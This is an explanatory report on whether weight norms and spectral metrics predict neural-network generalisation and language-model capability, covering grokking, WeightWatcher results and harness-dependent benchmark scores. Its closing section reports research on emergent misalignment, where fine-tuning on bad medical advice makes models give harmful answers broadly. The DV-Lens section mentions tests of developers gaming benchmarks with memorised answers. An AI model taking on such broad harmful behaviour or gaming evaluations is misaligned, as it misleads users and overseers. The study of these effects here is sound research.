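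With stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was about 10⁵ for small training sets and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 10⁻¹ and showed no consistent trend. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it started between 10⁵ and 10⁶ and fell by a factor of about 10,000 as the training set grew. Test error was similar in all three cases.

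A routine choice of settings changed the path norm, one of the better predictors in the earlier experiments, by a factor of about a million. Zhang and Louis suggest that each optimiser tends to reach a different kind of solution among the many that fit the data. They had found a comparable effect in linear regression, where how a norm grows with the amount of data depends on which solution training reaches.

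They also looked at what happens after a network reaches 100% accuracy on its training data. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, the parameter norm and the distance from initialisation kept growing, and the path norm rose from about 0.01 to 1 over the whole run. This growth probably happened because the cross-entropy loss keeps pushing the weights to get larger, as described earlier. With SGD, the parameter norm stayed nearly constant and the path norm slowly fell. The error on new images changed little with either optimiser.

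### Wrong labels and shuffled pixels

Corrupting the training labels makes a task harder, so a measure of the generalisation gap should increase as the share of wrong labels rises. In Zhang and Louis's tests on 10,000 images, whether the path norm increased depended on the learning rate. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm was between 10⁴ and 10⁵ and fell as they corrupted more labels. At 0.1, it was close to zero and rose as they corrupted more labels. With Adam, the learning rate also affected whether the path norm rose or fell.

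A bound that combines the parameter norm with sharpness was less sensitive to the training settings. However, it gave almost the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, even though the networks make far more mistakes on the photographs.

Another test used training and test images whose pixels had been rearranged in different random ways, which destroys almost everything useful that a network could learn. ResNet-50's error rate was 44–46% on a task where guessing gives about 50%. Its path norm ranged from 0.016 to about 3,375, depending on the optimiser and when training stopped. The path norm alone could not have shown that all these networks were nearly useless.

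### How much norms vary at equal accuracy

Zhang and Louis compared measures by calculating an instability score for each one. They took pairs of networks that had the same architecture and dataset, and whose test errors differed by at most 1 percentage point, and found the typical ratio between the two networks' values of that measure. The networks covered two datasets, three architectures, seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. They report the scores as natural logarithms, which the table converts into ratios.

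| Measure | Instability score | Typical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0 | 1 |
| Magnitude-aware flatness | 0.238 | 1.3 |
| Parameter norm | 0.895 | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 1.073 | 2.9 |
| Distance from initialisation | 1.405 | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | 65.5 | about 10²⁸ |

Magnitude-aware flatness is a relative of the sharpness measure that uses random changes to the weights instead of the worst possible ones.

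A ratio of 2.4 is large for a parameter norm, even though it is smaller than the other ratios. At a fixed RMS weight, a network needs about six times as many parameters to have a norm 2.4 times as large. Two equally accurate networks with the same architecture can therefore differ in norm as much as two networks of very different sizes.

Random seeds explain little of this. When Zhang and Louis considered only pairs with different training settings and subtracted the variation between seeds, the parameter norm's score rose to 1.10, a ratio of about 3. It rose because the original set included pairs that differed only in their seed, and these had similar norms.

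A measure can be stable without being useful. The parameter count is perfectly stable here because every network in a comparison has the same number of parameters, so it can't distinguish between them.

### Should a measure depend on the optimiser?

One reply is that a good measure should change with the optimiser, because different optimisers can find different functions, some of which generalise better than others.

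Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should change when the network's behaviour does. They object to measures that change by large factors while test error and predictions stay nearly the same. To separate the two cases, they either compare networks at matching points in training, such as when each first reaches 100% training accuracy, or use the learning-rate equivalence described earlier, which changes the norm without changing the function.

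Two classifiers with the same test error can make mistakes on different images, so some of the variation in the table could reflect real differences between functions. The learning-rate equivalence does not have this weakness. Applying it to a network with scale-invariant layers increased the path norm and several other measures by many orders of magnitude, while test error barely changed.

They recommend an alternative that does not use the trained weights. It estimates the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training data, and converts this into a bound on the error. The bound increased with the share of wrong labels and ranked the three datasets correctly by difficulty. But it depends only on the architecture and the training data, so it is the same for two networks that share both, even if one generalises better, and would not help decide which to release.

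### What carries over to language models

All of these experiments used image classifiers, and Jiang and colleagues note that theirs were small compared with deployed models. Their design would also need to change for language models. Strong and weak language models differ mostly in training loss rather than in generalisation gap, so training them all to the same loss would remove most of the difference between them. A better test would let the training loss vary and check whether the norm predicts the loss on new text, among models with the same architecture and data.

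Training settings would matter there too. AdamW's weight decay can stop the kind of norm growth Zhang and Louis saw with Adam, but the norm would still depend on each developer's learning rate and weight decay.

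## Comparing the quality of finished models by their weights

People who download a model often get little besides its weights and may not know its training data or settings, so a way to rank models from their weights alone would be useful to them. The best-known attempt, from 2020 and 2021, covered hundreds of public models. Its norm-based rankings were often good for closely related models, but they also placed a poorly trained language model above its better successors.

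### Four metrics

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, used an open tool called WeightWatcher to compute several metrics from the weight matrices of models that others had published. They compared these metrics with the accuracies that the publishers had reported. Martin and Peng work at Calculation Consulting, the consultancy behind WeightWatcher, so they had an interest in its metrics doing well, although they also published their code and results.

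The first two metrics are the logarithms of the squared Frobenius norm and the squared spectral norm, averaged over a model's weight matrices. The logarithm turns the product of layer norms in the generalisation bounds into a sum, and averaging removes the effect of having more layers. Both metrics therefore differ from the parameter norm. A model with 100 matrices of Frobenius norm 10 has a parameter norm of 100, and one with 400 such matrices has a parameter norm of 200, but both have the same average log squared Frobenius norm.

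The other two metrics also depend on how a matrix's stretching factors are distributed. The spectral norm is the largest of these factors, and their squares are the eigenvalues of WᵀW. In a large matrix of ordinary random numbers, the eigenvalues stop at a fairly sharp upper edge. In trained networks they often have a long tail, which Martin and colleagues describe with a power law in which the density of eigenvalues at λ is proportional to λ^(−α). If the tail starts at 1, about 10% of its eigenvalues are above 10 when α is 2, compared with about 0.1% when α is 4.

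A small α therefore means a heavy tail. Martin and colleagues draw on statistical physics to interpret a heavy tail as a sign that the layer has captured correlations at many scales. Their theory predicts that models with smaller α are better. They concede that "scale" is less well defined for images and text than for physical systems.

The third metric, weighted alpha, multiplies each matrix's α by the log of its largest eigenvalue and averages the results. The fourth, the log α-norm, uses all the eigenvalues and behaves similarly. For all four metrics, a lower value should mean a better model.

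The exponent α has a clear advantage over a norm because it stays the same when a whole weight matrix is rescaled. Multiplying a matrix W by 10, for instance, multiplies every eigenvalue of WᵀW by 100 without affecting α. But α can change when individual channels are rescaled, as engineers do before quantisation. If W has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the eigenvalues of WᵀW are 45 and 5, a ratio of 9. Multiplying only the first row by 10 raises the ratio to about 37, even though the next layer can cancel the change.

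### Where norms rank models well

The main results cover four series of image classifiers. The table gives R², the share of variation in accuracy that a straight-line fit to the metric accounts for.

| Series | Models | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
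| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The direction of these correlations is easy to misread because the caption of the published table refers to test error. The rank correlations in the table are negative, and according to the text, smaller norms go with higher accuracy. The negative signs fit that statement only if the correlations are with accuracy. R² is the same either way, because error is 100% minus accuracy.

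These results are much better than the parameter norm's in the controlled experiments on the generalisation gap. In ResNet-1K, the Frobenius metric put about 90% of pairs in the right order, and weighted alpha about 95%. But three of the four series have six models or fewer, and a random ordering would put four DenseNets in perfect order one time in 24.

Depth is another possible explanation. In the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet series, the shallowest model was the least accurate and the deepest was the most accurate, so the number of layers would also have ranked them well. Martin and colleagues compare their four metrics with one another but give no score for depth or parameter count, so the table does not show that norms provide any information beyond these two measures.

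The broader results in the supplement to the 2020 preprint are much less consistent. On a set of 12 VGG models, R² falls to 0.63 for the Frobenius metric and 0.27 for weighted alpha. On SqueezeNext, a family of small classifiers, R² is 0.05 for the Frobenius metric and 0.42 for weighted alpha. The order reverses for ResNets trained to recognise bird species, with 0.94 for the Frobenius metric and 0.08 for weighted alpha. Across all 27 combinations of architecture and dataset that Martin and colleagues list, the plain average of R² is 0.66 for the Frobenius metric and 0.68 for weighted alpha. Weighted alpha has a modest advantage, with the higher R² in 17 of the 27.

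Even these averages probably make the norm metrics look better than they are. Martin and colleagues removed two outliers after looking at the plots and dropped one series because it showed no trend with the norm metrics. Their overall summary also includes only series in which the metrics correlate with test error in the expected direction. Someone with a new model can't apply that filter without already knowing the test errors.

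### GPT, GPT-2 and scale collapse

The same study compared OpenAI's first GPT model with the four sizes of its successor, GPT-2. GPT2-small has the same number of layers as GPT but was trained on more and better data. The larger GPT-2 models have more layers and wider matrices, and they perform better.

| Model | Matrices | Average log Frobenius norm | Weighted alpha | Rough parameter norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
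| GPT | 49 | 1.64 | 7.01 | 310 |
| GPT2-small | 49 | 2.04 | 9.62 | 770 |
| GPT2-medium | 98 | 2.08 | 9.74 | 1,190 |
| GPT2-large | 146 | 1.85 | 7.67 | 860 |
| GPT2-xl | 194 | 1.86 | 7.17 | 1,010 |

The average log Frobenius norm falls from 2.08 for GPT2-medium to 1.86 for GPT2-xl, as expected if a smaller norm indicates a better model. But GPT, the weakest of the five models, has the smallest norm. If the table's rows list the models in their true order of quality, the metric ranks only four of the ten pairs correctly. Weighted alpha also gives GPT the best score.

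The last column is a rough calculation of the parameter norm. It assumes that all of a model's matrices have the average value and that the logarithms are to base 10, which fits the eigenvalues quoted for GPT. This gives yet another order, in which the better model has the larger norm in eight of the ten pairs. Counting the matrices does at least as well, with nine pairs right and a tie between GPT and GPT2-small. So whether better models have larger or smaller norms depends on whether one averages over the matrices or adds them up.

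Martin and colleagues attribute GPT's low values to what they call scale collapse, in which the size of some layers changes dramatically while others stay about the same. They see the unusually small spectral norms of many of GPT's matrices as a symptom of poor training, though a user who had learned that smaller norms are better would take them for a strength.

They found a similar problem in a compressed version of ResNet20, a small image classifier. It was less accurate than the original (91.02% against 91.45%) but had smaller spectral norms on average. This is weaker evidence than the GPT case because the accuracy gap is only 43 of the 10,000 test images.

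The unweighted average of α detects poorly trained models better than weighted alpha does. Some of GPT's matrices have exponents as high as 12, while none of GPT2-small's is above 6. Weighted alpha hides this difference because it multiplies α by the log of the largest eigenvalue, and GPT's largest eigenvalues are small enough to offset its worse exponents. But average α hardly distinguishes the larger GPT-2 models, with 3.82 for medium, 3.97 for large and 3.81 for xl, while weighted alpha separates them correctly. To choose between the metrics, a user would therefore need to know already whether the model was badly trained, which is often what they want to find out.

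Part of the difference between GPT and GPT2-small may also have a simpler explanation. Martin and colleagues treat the two as the same architecture, but in GPT2-small OpenAI moved the normalisation steps from after each block to before it. That changes which rescalings of the weights leave a transformer's output the same, so it could change their size for reasons unrelated to data quality.

### Why a ranking stops at the edge of a family

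The models in a published series usually come from one team, which trains them all with similar settings. Since the learning rate and weight decay largely determine the norm of many layers, keeping them roughly constant removes a large source of variation in the norm. Models from different series differ in both training settings and architecture.

Power-law exponents (α) also differ between architectures that all work well. In the deepest ResNet, α stays near 2 through most of the network. In VGG models it climbs from about 2 to about 5 before the last few layers, and in DenseNets it reaches 8 in some layers. Martin and colleagues advise caution when comparing very different architectures with either kind of metric.

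The choice of which matrices to measure also matters more when comparing models from different families. The study left out the embedding matrices, which turn tokens into vectors, because they are on a different scale. In GPT, the largest eigenvalue of the first embedding matrix is around 100,000, compared with 10 to 100 for most other layers. Its Frobenius norm is therefore at least about 316, so this one matrix would contribute about as much to the parameter norm as the other 49 together. A larger vocabulary alone could give a model a larger norm.

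### Newer ways of reading quality from weights

Researchers have continued to study the spectra of weight matrices in much larger language models. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) describes metrics of the heavy tail as surprisingly strong predictors for both image and language models. It looks for a statistical reason using the Bayes free energy, the negative log of the kind of evidence that MacKay used to score networks in 1991. An explanation would make it less likely that the correlation is an accident of which models people publish. It would not establish how much the spectrum would improve predictions based on a model's size and training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

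*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts a new model's benchmark scores by comparing it with other models rather than by using a formula. It summarises the new model's spectra, finds the most similar models in a reference pool, and averages their scores, giving closer matches more weight. If the two closest models have similarities of 0.95 and 0.90 and scores of 70 and 60, their distances are 0.05 and 0.10, so the first counts twice as much and the predicted score is about 66.7.

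Predicting a new model's score from the scores of models with similar weights could work even if the comparison doesn't measure quality. Many public models are fine-tuned copies of a few base models, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. The closest match to a fine-tuned Llama model may therefore be another Llama model of the same size, with a similar score. A convincing test would exclude all relatives of the new model from the comparison, then check whether the prediction beats the average score of models with a similar parameter count or training compute.

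*DV-Lens* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent result, a ranking of 48 language models with between 135 million and about 14 billion parameters. For each column of a weight matrix, the paper estimates how strengthening the column's contribution would change the model's score for every token in the vocabulary, averaged over 2,000 prompts. It then sorts the columns of each matrix into 32 groups with similar effects and replaces every column with the average of its group. A model's "DV-Complexity" is the fraction of the squared Frobenius norm that this replacement removes, averaged over all the matrices.

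The small matrix from earlier has the columns (3, 4) and (0, 5). If both are in one group, their average is (1.5, 4.5), and replacing both columns with it removes 5 of the original 50, a score of 10%. A high score means the columns do not reduce to a few repeated patterns. The score is a fraction, so multiplying the whole matrix by 10 does not change it. Multiplying just the first row by 10 raises the score to 48%, so this measure also depends on how a developer scales individual channels.

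Across the 48 models, DV-Complexity had a rank correlation of 0.904 with average performance on five benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models in the same order. The correlation stayed between 0.888 and 0.909 when any one family of models was left out. This is stronger evidence than Martin and colleagues had that such a measure can compare models across families.

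When Cui and colleagues formed the groups at random, the correlation was only 0.216. When they grouped the columns by their raw weights, without prompts, it was 0.800. The 95% interval for the difference between this and the 0.904 obtained with prompts runs from −0.02 to 0.31, so the prompts may not have helped. If they did not, these models can be ranked fairly well from the weights alone, using a measure that divides out the size of each matrix. The information about quality would then be in how the weights are arranged, which the parameter norm does not measure.

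None of these controls holds the parameter count fixed. The largest models in the sample have about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, and larger models usually do better on benchmarks. Size could also affect the score directly, because every matrix gets 32 groups, and their averages may capture less of a wide matrix than of a narrow one. About twenty of the models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and measuring the correlation among those alone would be a much better test. Training compute would be a harder baseline to beat, because it also reflects the amount of training data, which can differ greatly between models of the same size.

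Cui and colleagues also tested whether a developer could cheat, by training six models on the benchmark answers. The models' benchmark ranks rose, while their DV-Complexity ranks hardly moved. Cui and colleagues present this as a strength, and it is one for detecting memorised answers. But parameter count would pass the same test perfectly, because fine-tuning doesn't change it. The measure may also miss real skills that a model gains in a short fine-tuning run, which would be a serious weakness in a measure of risk.

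The method is also limited in practice because it requires running each model on 2,000 prompts and tracing the effects of its weights through the later layers. Anyone equipped to do that could run a benchmark instead.

### One set of weights, many scores

A language model's score depends on its harness as well as its weights, which limits how well even the best ranking by weights can predict the score. The harness is the software that feeds the model inputs, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. Changing the harness can change the score substantially, even when the weights stay the same.

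ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a clear recent example. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to explore to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for OpenAI's latest flagship model, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. Both scores were published on the same day in September 2026.

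The harnesses differ in what the model keeps between turns. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to make them fit.

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. The difference is just as large when the settings are the same.

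| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same weights scored from 17.5% to 99.9%. Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than it did in its best result in the Standard harness.

Differences between harnesses also complicate any attempt to check a weight-based measure against published scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. A measure fitted to those two scores would partly reflect the difference between harnesses.

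The best score a model can reach in any harness is a reasonable target to predict from its weights, since that is the figure that matters for risk, but nobody knows that score when the model comes out. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported much better results for GPT-5.6 Sol in a harness that kept its reasoning and condensed old context. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, but the model's best known score had still gone up with no change to its weights.

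## Whether training prefers solutions with a smaller norm

Models that differ in size, architecture or training settings can have different norms for reasons unrelated to quality. Comparing two solutions to the same task in the same network removes most of these differences. If training moves towards the solution with the smaller norm, and that solution also works better on new data, the norm measures something useful. Most of the evidence comes from small networks trained on arithmetic.

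### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

In addition modulo 113, the count starts again after 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 is 37. There are 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add. Researchers train a small network on a fraction of these pairs, such as 30%, and test it on the rest.

The network soon gets every training question right and almost every test question wrong, because it has memorised the answers. Test accuracy can then stay low for thousands of steps before it climbs to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues discovered this delayed jump and called it grokking. Nanda and colleagues later found that, in the meantime, the network learns to represent numbers as angles and add them with trigonometric identities, which handle the wrap-around automatically.

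A network can bring its training loss close to zero either by memorising the answers or by learning the general rule. Something other than the training loss must therefore move it from memorising to the rule, and the weight norm was an early candidate.

### Holding the norm fixed

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) scaled a network's starting weights to a chosen norm, then trained the network, rescaling the weights after every step to keep that norm. They repeated this for many norms. The training loss is high when the norm is too small to fit the data and close to zero at any larger norm, so its plot against the norm is L-shaped. The plot of the test loss is U-shaped, because the network does well on new data only within a middle range of norms.

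On this account, grokking happens when the norm starts above the good range or grows past it during memorisation. The network quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training data, and weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights into the good range. If only weight decay changes the weights, shrinking the norm from w₀ to w₁ takes about ln(w₀/w₁)/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. With η = 0.001, halving the norm takes about 690 steps if λ = 1 and about 6,900 if λ = 0.1. For a transformer learning modular addition, the time to generalise was indeed inversely proportional to the weight decay, over roughly two orders of magnitude.

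Liu and colleagues also produced grokking by starting with larger weights. They trained a small network to imitate another network, starting at twice the usual norm. Without weight decay it never generalised, with a little it generalised late, and with more it generalised sooner. When it started at half the usual norm, it generalised quickly every time. They also trained an older type of language model to classify 1,000 film reviews, starting at six times the usual norm. It fitted its training data within 100 steps but began to generalise only after about 1,000 steps. Holding the transformer's norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value almost eliminated the delay in generalising on modular addition.

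Most of these effects depend on having little data. With the full set of film reviews, training and test error followed similar curves, so the network had no range of norms at which it fitted its training data but failed on new reviews. Liu and colleagues had not seen clear signs of grokking in large language models, which train on far more text.

### Can there be a best norm?

Rescaling a ReLU network that has learned the general rule can give it any norm above some minimum without changing its answers. Because of this scale symmetry, the function the network computes can't determine the best norm. Test loss rises at large norms only because training that starts from large weights usually finds a different solution there.

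This leaves a weaker claim, that large starting weights make training more likely to find solutions that don't generalise. A developer can use this claim to choose starting weights, but not to tell from a trained network's norm whether its solution generalises.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested whether a network has to reach a particular norm before it generalises. In ordinary training on arithmetic with a 59-hour clock, test accuracy passed 90% at a norm between 54.8 and 56.4, whether they trained on 30% or 65% of the questions. They then held the norm at levels from 0.85 to 1.15 times the usual value. The networks generalised at every level, but took exponentially longer at higher ones. Across several clock sizes, raising the norm by a tenth of the usual value roughly doubled the time they took to generalise. A network held at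 a large norm can therefore appear unable to generalise when it only needs more time.

The usual value also changed with the weight decay, from about 49 at λ = 3 to 63 at λ = 0.3. Adding layer normalisation, a standard component of language models, changed the effect too, because it lets the size of many weights change without changing what the network computes. This is a preprint about very small networks, but its results suggest that the norm affects how fast a network generalises rather than whether it can.

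### Which solution is cheaper

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation that doesn't assume a best norm. They suppose that one circuit, or mechanism inside the network, memorises the training answers while another computes the general rule. A circuit is more efficient if it produces larger scores for the right answers with the same parameter norm.

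Suppose the general circuit needs a squared norm of 2 to give the right answer a score of 1, and the memorising circuit needs 4. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies both the scores and the squared norm by c², so the squared norm grows in proportion to the score. Both circuits are right on the training questions, so their scores add up there. If the combined score stays at 10, the training loss stays the same, but the squared norm is 40 with memorisation alone, 30 with an even split and 20 with the general circuit alone. Weight decay can therefore keep lowering the total loss by shifting the score from the memorising circuit to the general one, until memorisation is gone.

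The result depends on depth. In a one-layer version of the same example, the squared norm grows with the square of the score, so the combination with the smallest norm gets two thirds of the score from the general rule and one third from memorisation. Varma and colleagues find that both outcomes are possible in their simplified model. To explain delayed generalisation, they also need the memorising circuit to develop faster than the generalising one. When both circuits developed at the same speed in their simulation, the network generalised from the start.

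This theory predicts that memorisation needs a smaller norm than a general rule when the dataset is below some critical size. The norm a general rule needs stays the same however many questions there are, while memorisation needs a larger norm with each new answer. To measure these norms, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on enough data that the general rule produced nearly all of the output. For the same score, the memorising networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, and the others did not. The norm needed varied a lot between random seeds, and some memorising networks needed a smaller norm than some of the general ones.

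They then took networks that had learned the rule from all the questions and continued training them on a small subset. When the subset was below the critical size, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, even though the network already answered every question in the subset correctly. They call this ungrokking. Near the critical size, a few runs out of 200 settled between the two solutions, including one with a test accuracy of 83%.

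Ungrokking is some of the best evidence that training with weight decay moves towards solutions with a smaller norm. It also shows that these solutions can be worse, because with too little data a network lowers its norm by losing the rule it had learned.

The strength of the weight decay made almost no difference to how much the networks forgot, although stronger decay usually gives smaller weights. The theory therefore compares the norms that two solutions need in the same network, and measuring a single norm can't show which one training reached. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because grokking sometimes happens without weight decay.

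### Generalising while the norm rises

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) reports one such case. A two-layer network trained on arithmetic modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay, grokked while its norm increased.

One explanation for delayed generalisation is lazy training, in which the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model built on its random starting features. Those features can be enough to fit the training data, but they aren't suited to the task, so the network does badly on new data. It generalises later, when the features begin to change.

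Large starting weights make a network lazy because a small relative change in them is enough to fit the data. Multiplying the network's output by a constant has the same effect. If the constant is 100, the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far to change the output by a given amount. Kumar and colleagues found that in a two-layer network, dividing the output constant by four roughly cancelled the effect of doubling the starting weights. By changing only this constant, not the starting norm, they made grokking disappear on handwritten digits and in a transformer learning modular addition. They conclude that the norm is "not inherently fundamental".

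*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses the same two phases mathematically and treats weight decay as something that can trigger or speed up the second phase.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, asked why deeper networks trained with cross-entropy usually do need weight decay. Once every training answer is right, such networks keep lowering their loss by scaling up their weights. The loss calculation sums the exponentials of all the scores, and computers usually store these numbers to about seven digits. When the right answer's score is about 17 above the others, the other exponentials are too small to change the sum. The computed loss becomes exactly zero, the gradient from the correct answer disappears, and the network stops improving before it finds the rule.

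Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly. Networks then grokked modular addition and two other tasks without weight decay, while their norms rose substantially.

They also built an optimiser that removes the part of each gradient that points along the weights. With its plain gradient descent version, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no long delay. Each step is perpendicular to the weights, so it can only increase their norm. The network therefore learned the general rule faster than usual even though its norm never fell.

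These experiments explain why weight decay helps even if the general solution does not need a small norm. Weight decay counteracts the useless scaling-up, and the norm falls as a side effect. Truong and colleagues also cite Golechha, who found grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews while the norm rose, and Minegishi and colleagues, who found that a sparse network could generalise faster than a dense one with the same norm.

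On some tasks, the solution that generalises may have a larger norm than the one that memorises. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, argue that under weight decay, generalisation can lag behind memorisation only if memorisation has the larger norm. One of their tests was sparse parity, where a network must tell whether a few hidden positions in a string of bits contain an odd or even number of ones. In all 15 runs, the norm was larger at the end than when the network first fitted the training data, and there was no delay. Their later paper does report grokking on sparse parity, so the result may depend on the set-up. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the correlation between norm and grokking as widely observed, but adds that the causal relationship "remains unclear".

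### Memorisation outside arithmetic

If memorising each new example increases the norm, a network that has memorised more should have a larger norm. A blog experiment, *How does memorization affect l2?*, tested this with random labels, using a network with roughly 10,000 parameters and training sets of 50 to 25,600 examples. The increase in norm during training grew steadily up to 1,600 examples, peaked at 3,200 and then fell. The post suggests that the peak is near the most the network can memorise. If the network stores about 2 bits per parameter and each label takes 4.1 bits, that limit would be around 5,000 examples. Beyond it, the examples pull the weights in conflicting directions. Every run lasted only 1,000 steps, so longer training might move the peak. Still, in this experiment the same growth in norm could occur in a network that had memorised a small dataset and in one that had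 failed to memorise a large dataset.

For language models, there is better evidence about weight decay than about the norm itself. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that in OLMo-2 models with 1 billion parameters, the gap between loss on training text and on new text shrank steadily as weight decay increased.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) looked at which passages the Pythia models could recite. Much of the memorisation happened very early, before the models had learned basic general patterns, as in grokking. Weight decay and training on other text both worked against passages that appeared many times, which suggests that the models kept them because they kept seeing them. Both worked less strongly against passages that the models memorised after only a few appearances, so weight decay doesn't simply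 erase rare memorised text and leave the rest.

### Smaller weights and better reasoning

In *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025) report the largest experiment in favour of small norms. They trained pairs of language models on the same data but with different starting weights and weight decay. They aimed to make memorisation harder, so that the model would have to learn rules that cover many examples.

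Hang and colleagues set the standard deviation of the starting weights to d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to a layer. For a layer with 2,048 inputs, the common choice of γ = 0.5 gives about 0.022, while γ = 1 gives about 0.0005. The first pair of models had 0.9 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens, one with γ = 0.5 and a weight decay of 0.1, the other with γ = 1 and a weight decay of 1. The second pair had 2.4 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens. They used γ = 0.58 for the small-weight model in this pair, partly because very small starting weights made training unstable.

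| Benchmark | 0.9B, usual settings | 0.9B, small weights | 2.4B, usual settings | 2.4B, small weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 21.8 | 40.2 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 5.9 | 11.5 | 34.3 | 35.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 57.7 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 76.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 49.9 | 52.5 | 60.4 | 64.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 17.6 | 21.5 | 30.6 | 30.1 |

Averaged over 15 benchmarks, the gain was about 4.6 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger one. These gains are large for a change that adds no parameters or data. Hang and colleagues also trained models with 180 million parameters using various combinations of γ and weight decay, and those with smaller norms generally scored higher.

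This is a real correlation between norm and capability among models with the same architecture and data. It doesn't show that the small norm caused the improvement, since the starting scale and weight decay also affect how fast different parts of the network learn. The relationship also changed within a single run. In the better 2.4-billion-parameter model, the norm rose throughout training as its scores improved. In the other, the norm rose and then fell, and scores improved faster during the fall.

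The model with the smaller norm was the more capable of the two. This matters for safety because a rule that treated a small norm as a sign of low capability would have ranked them in the wrong order.

### When the harmful solution is the cheap one

Fine-tuning offers another comparison between two solutions in the same network, and this one bears directly on safety. When developers fine-tune a language model on harmful examples from one narrow area, the model often becomes harmful in unrelated areas too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) investigates why training produces this broad solution instead of a narrow one.

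In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions, but also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Adding good advice from other areas to the training data didn't limit the bad answers to medicine. The model was still broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. When they diluted the bad advice enough to remove the broad misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

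Penalising any change in the model's behaviour outside medicine worked. The penalty used the KL divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities are from the original's. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. A narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce it.

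Turner and colleagues compared the two solutions by scaling each fine-tuning change up and down and measuring the loss on the medical training data. The broad solution reached a lower loss, usually at a smaller norm. This held for a steering vector, a single vector added to the model's internal activity, and for two sizes of LoRA adapter, which adds the product of two small trained matrices to a frozen weight matrix. Scaling one LoRA matrix up and the other down by the same factor leaves their product unchanged, as in the earlier examples of scale symmetry. A single steering vector doesn't have this symmetry, so its norm is the easiest to interpret.

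The broad solution was also more stable, in that adding random noise raised its loss more slowly. When Turner and colleagues continued training from the narrow solution without the KL penalty, the model became broadly misaligned again.

The comparison isn't entirely even because the penalty imposed an extra requirement on the narrow solution, which should therefore fit the medical data somewhat less well. But the model's return to broad misalignment shows that the penalty was keeping it at the narrow solution.

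In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers suggested a possible reason. A narrow model has to recognise medical questions before it gives bad advice, and cross-entropy heavily penalises occasional failures to do so. Suppose a broad model gives the expected bad answer a probability of 0.5 on every medical question, for a loss of 0.69. A narrow model gives it 0.6 on 95% of medical questions, but only 0.001 on the 5% it fails to recognise. The narrow model's average loss is 0.83, which is worse even though it does better on 95% of the questions. The researchers have not confirmed this explanation.

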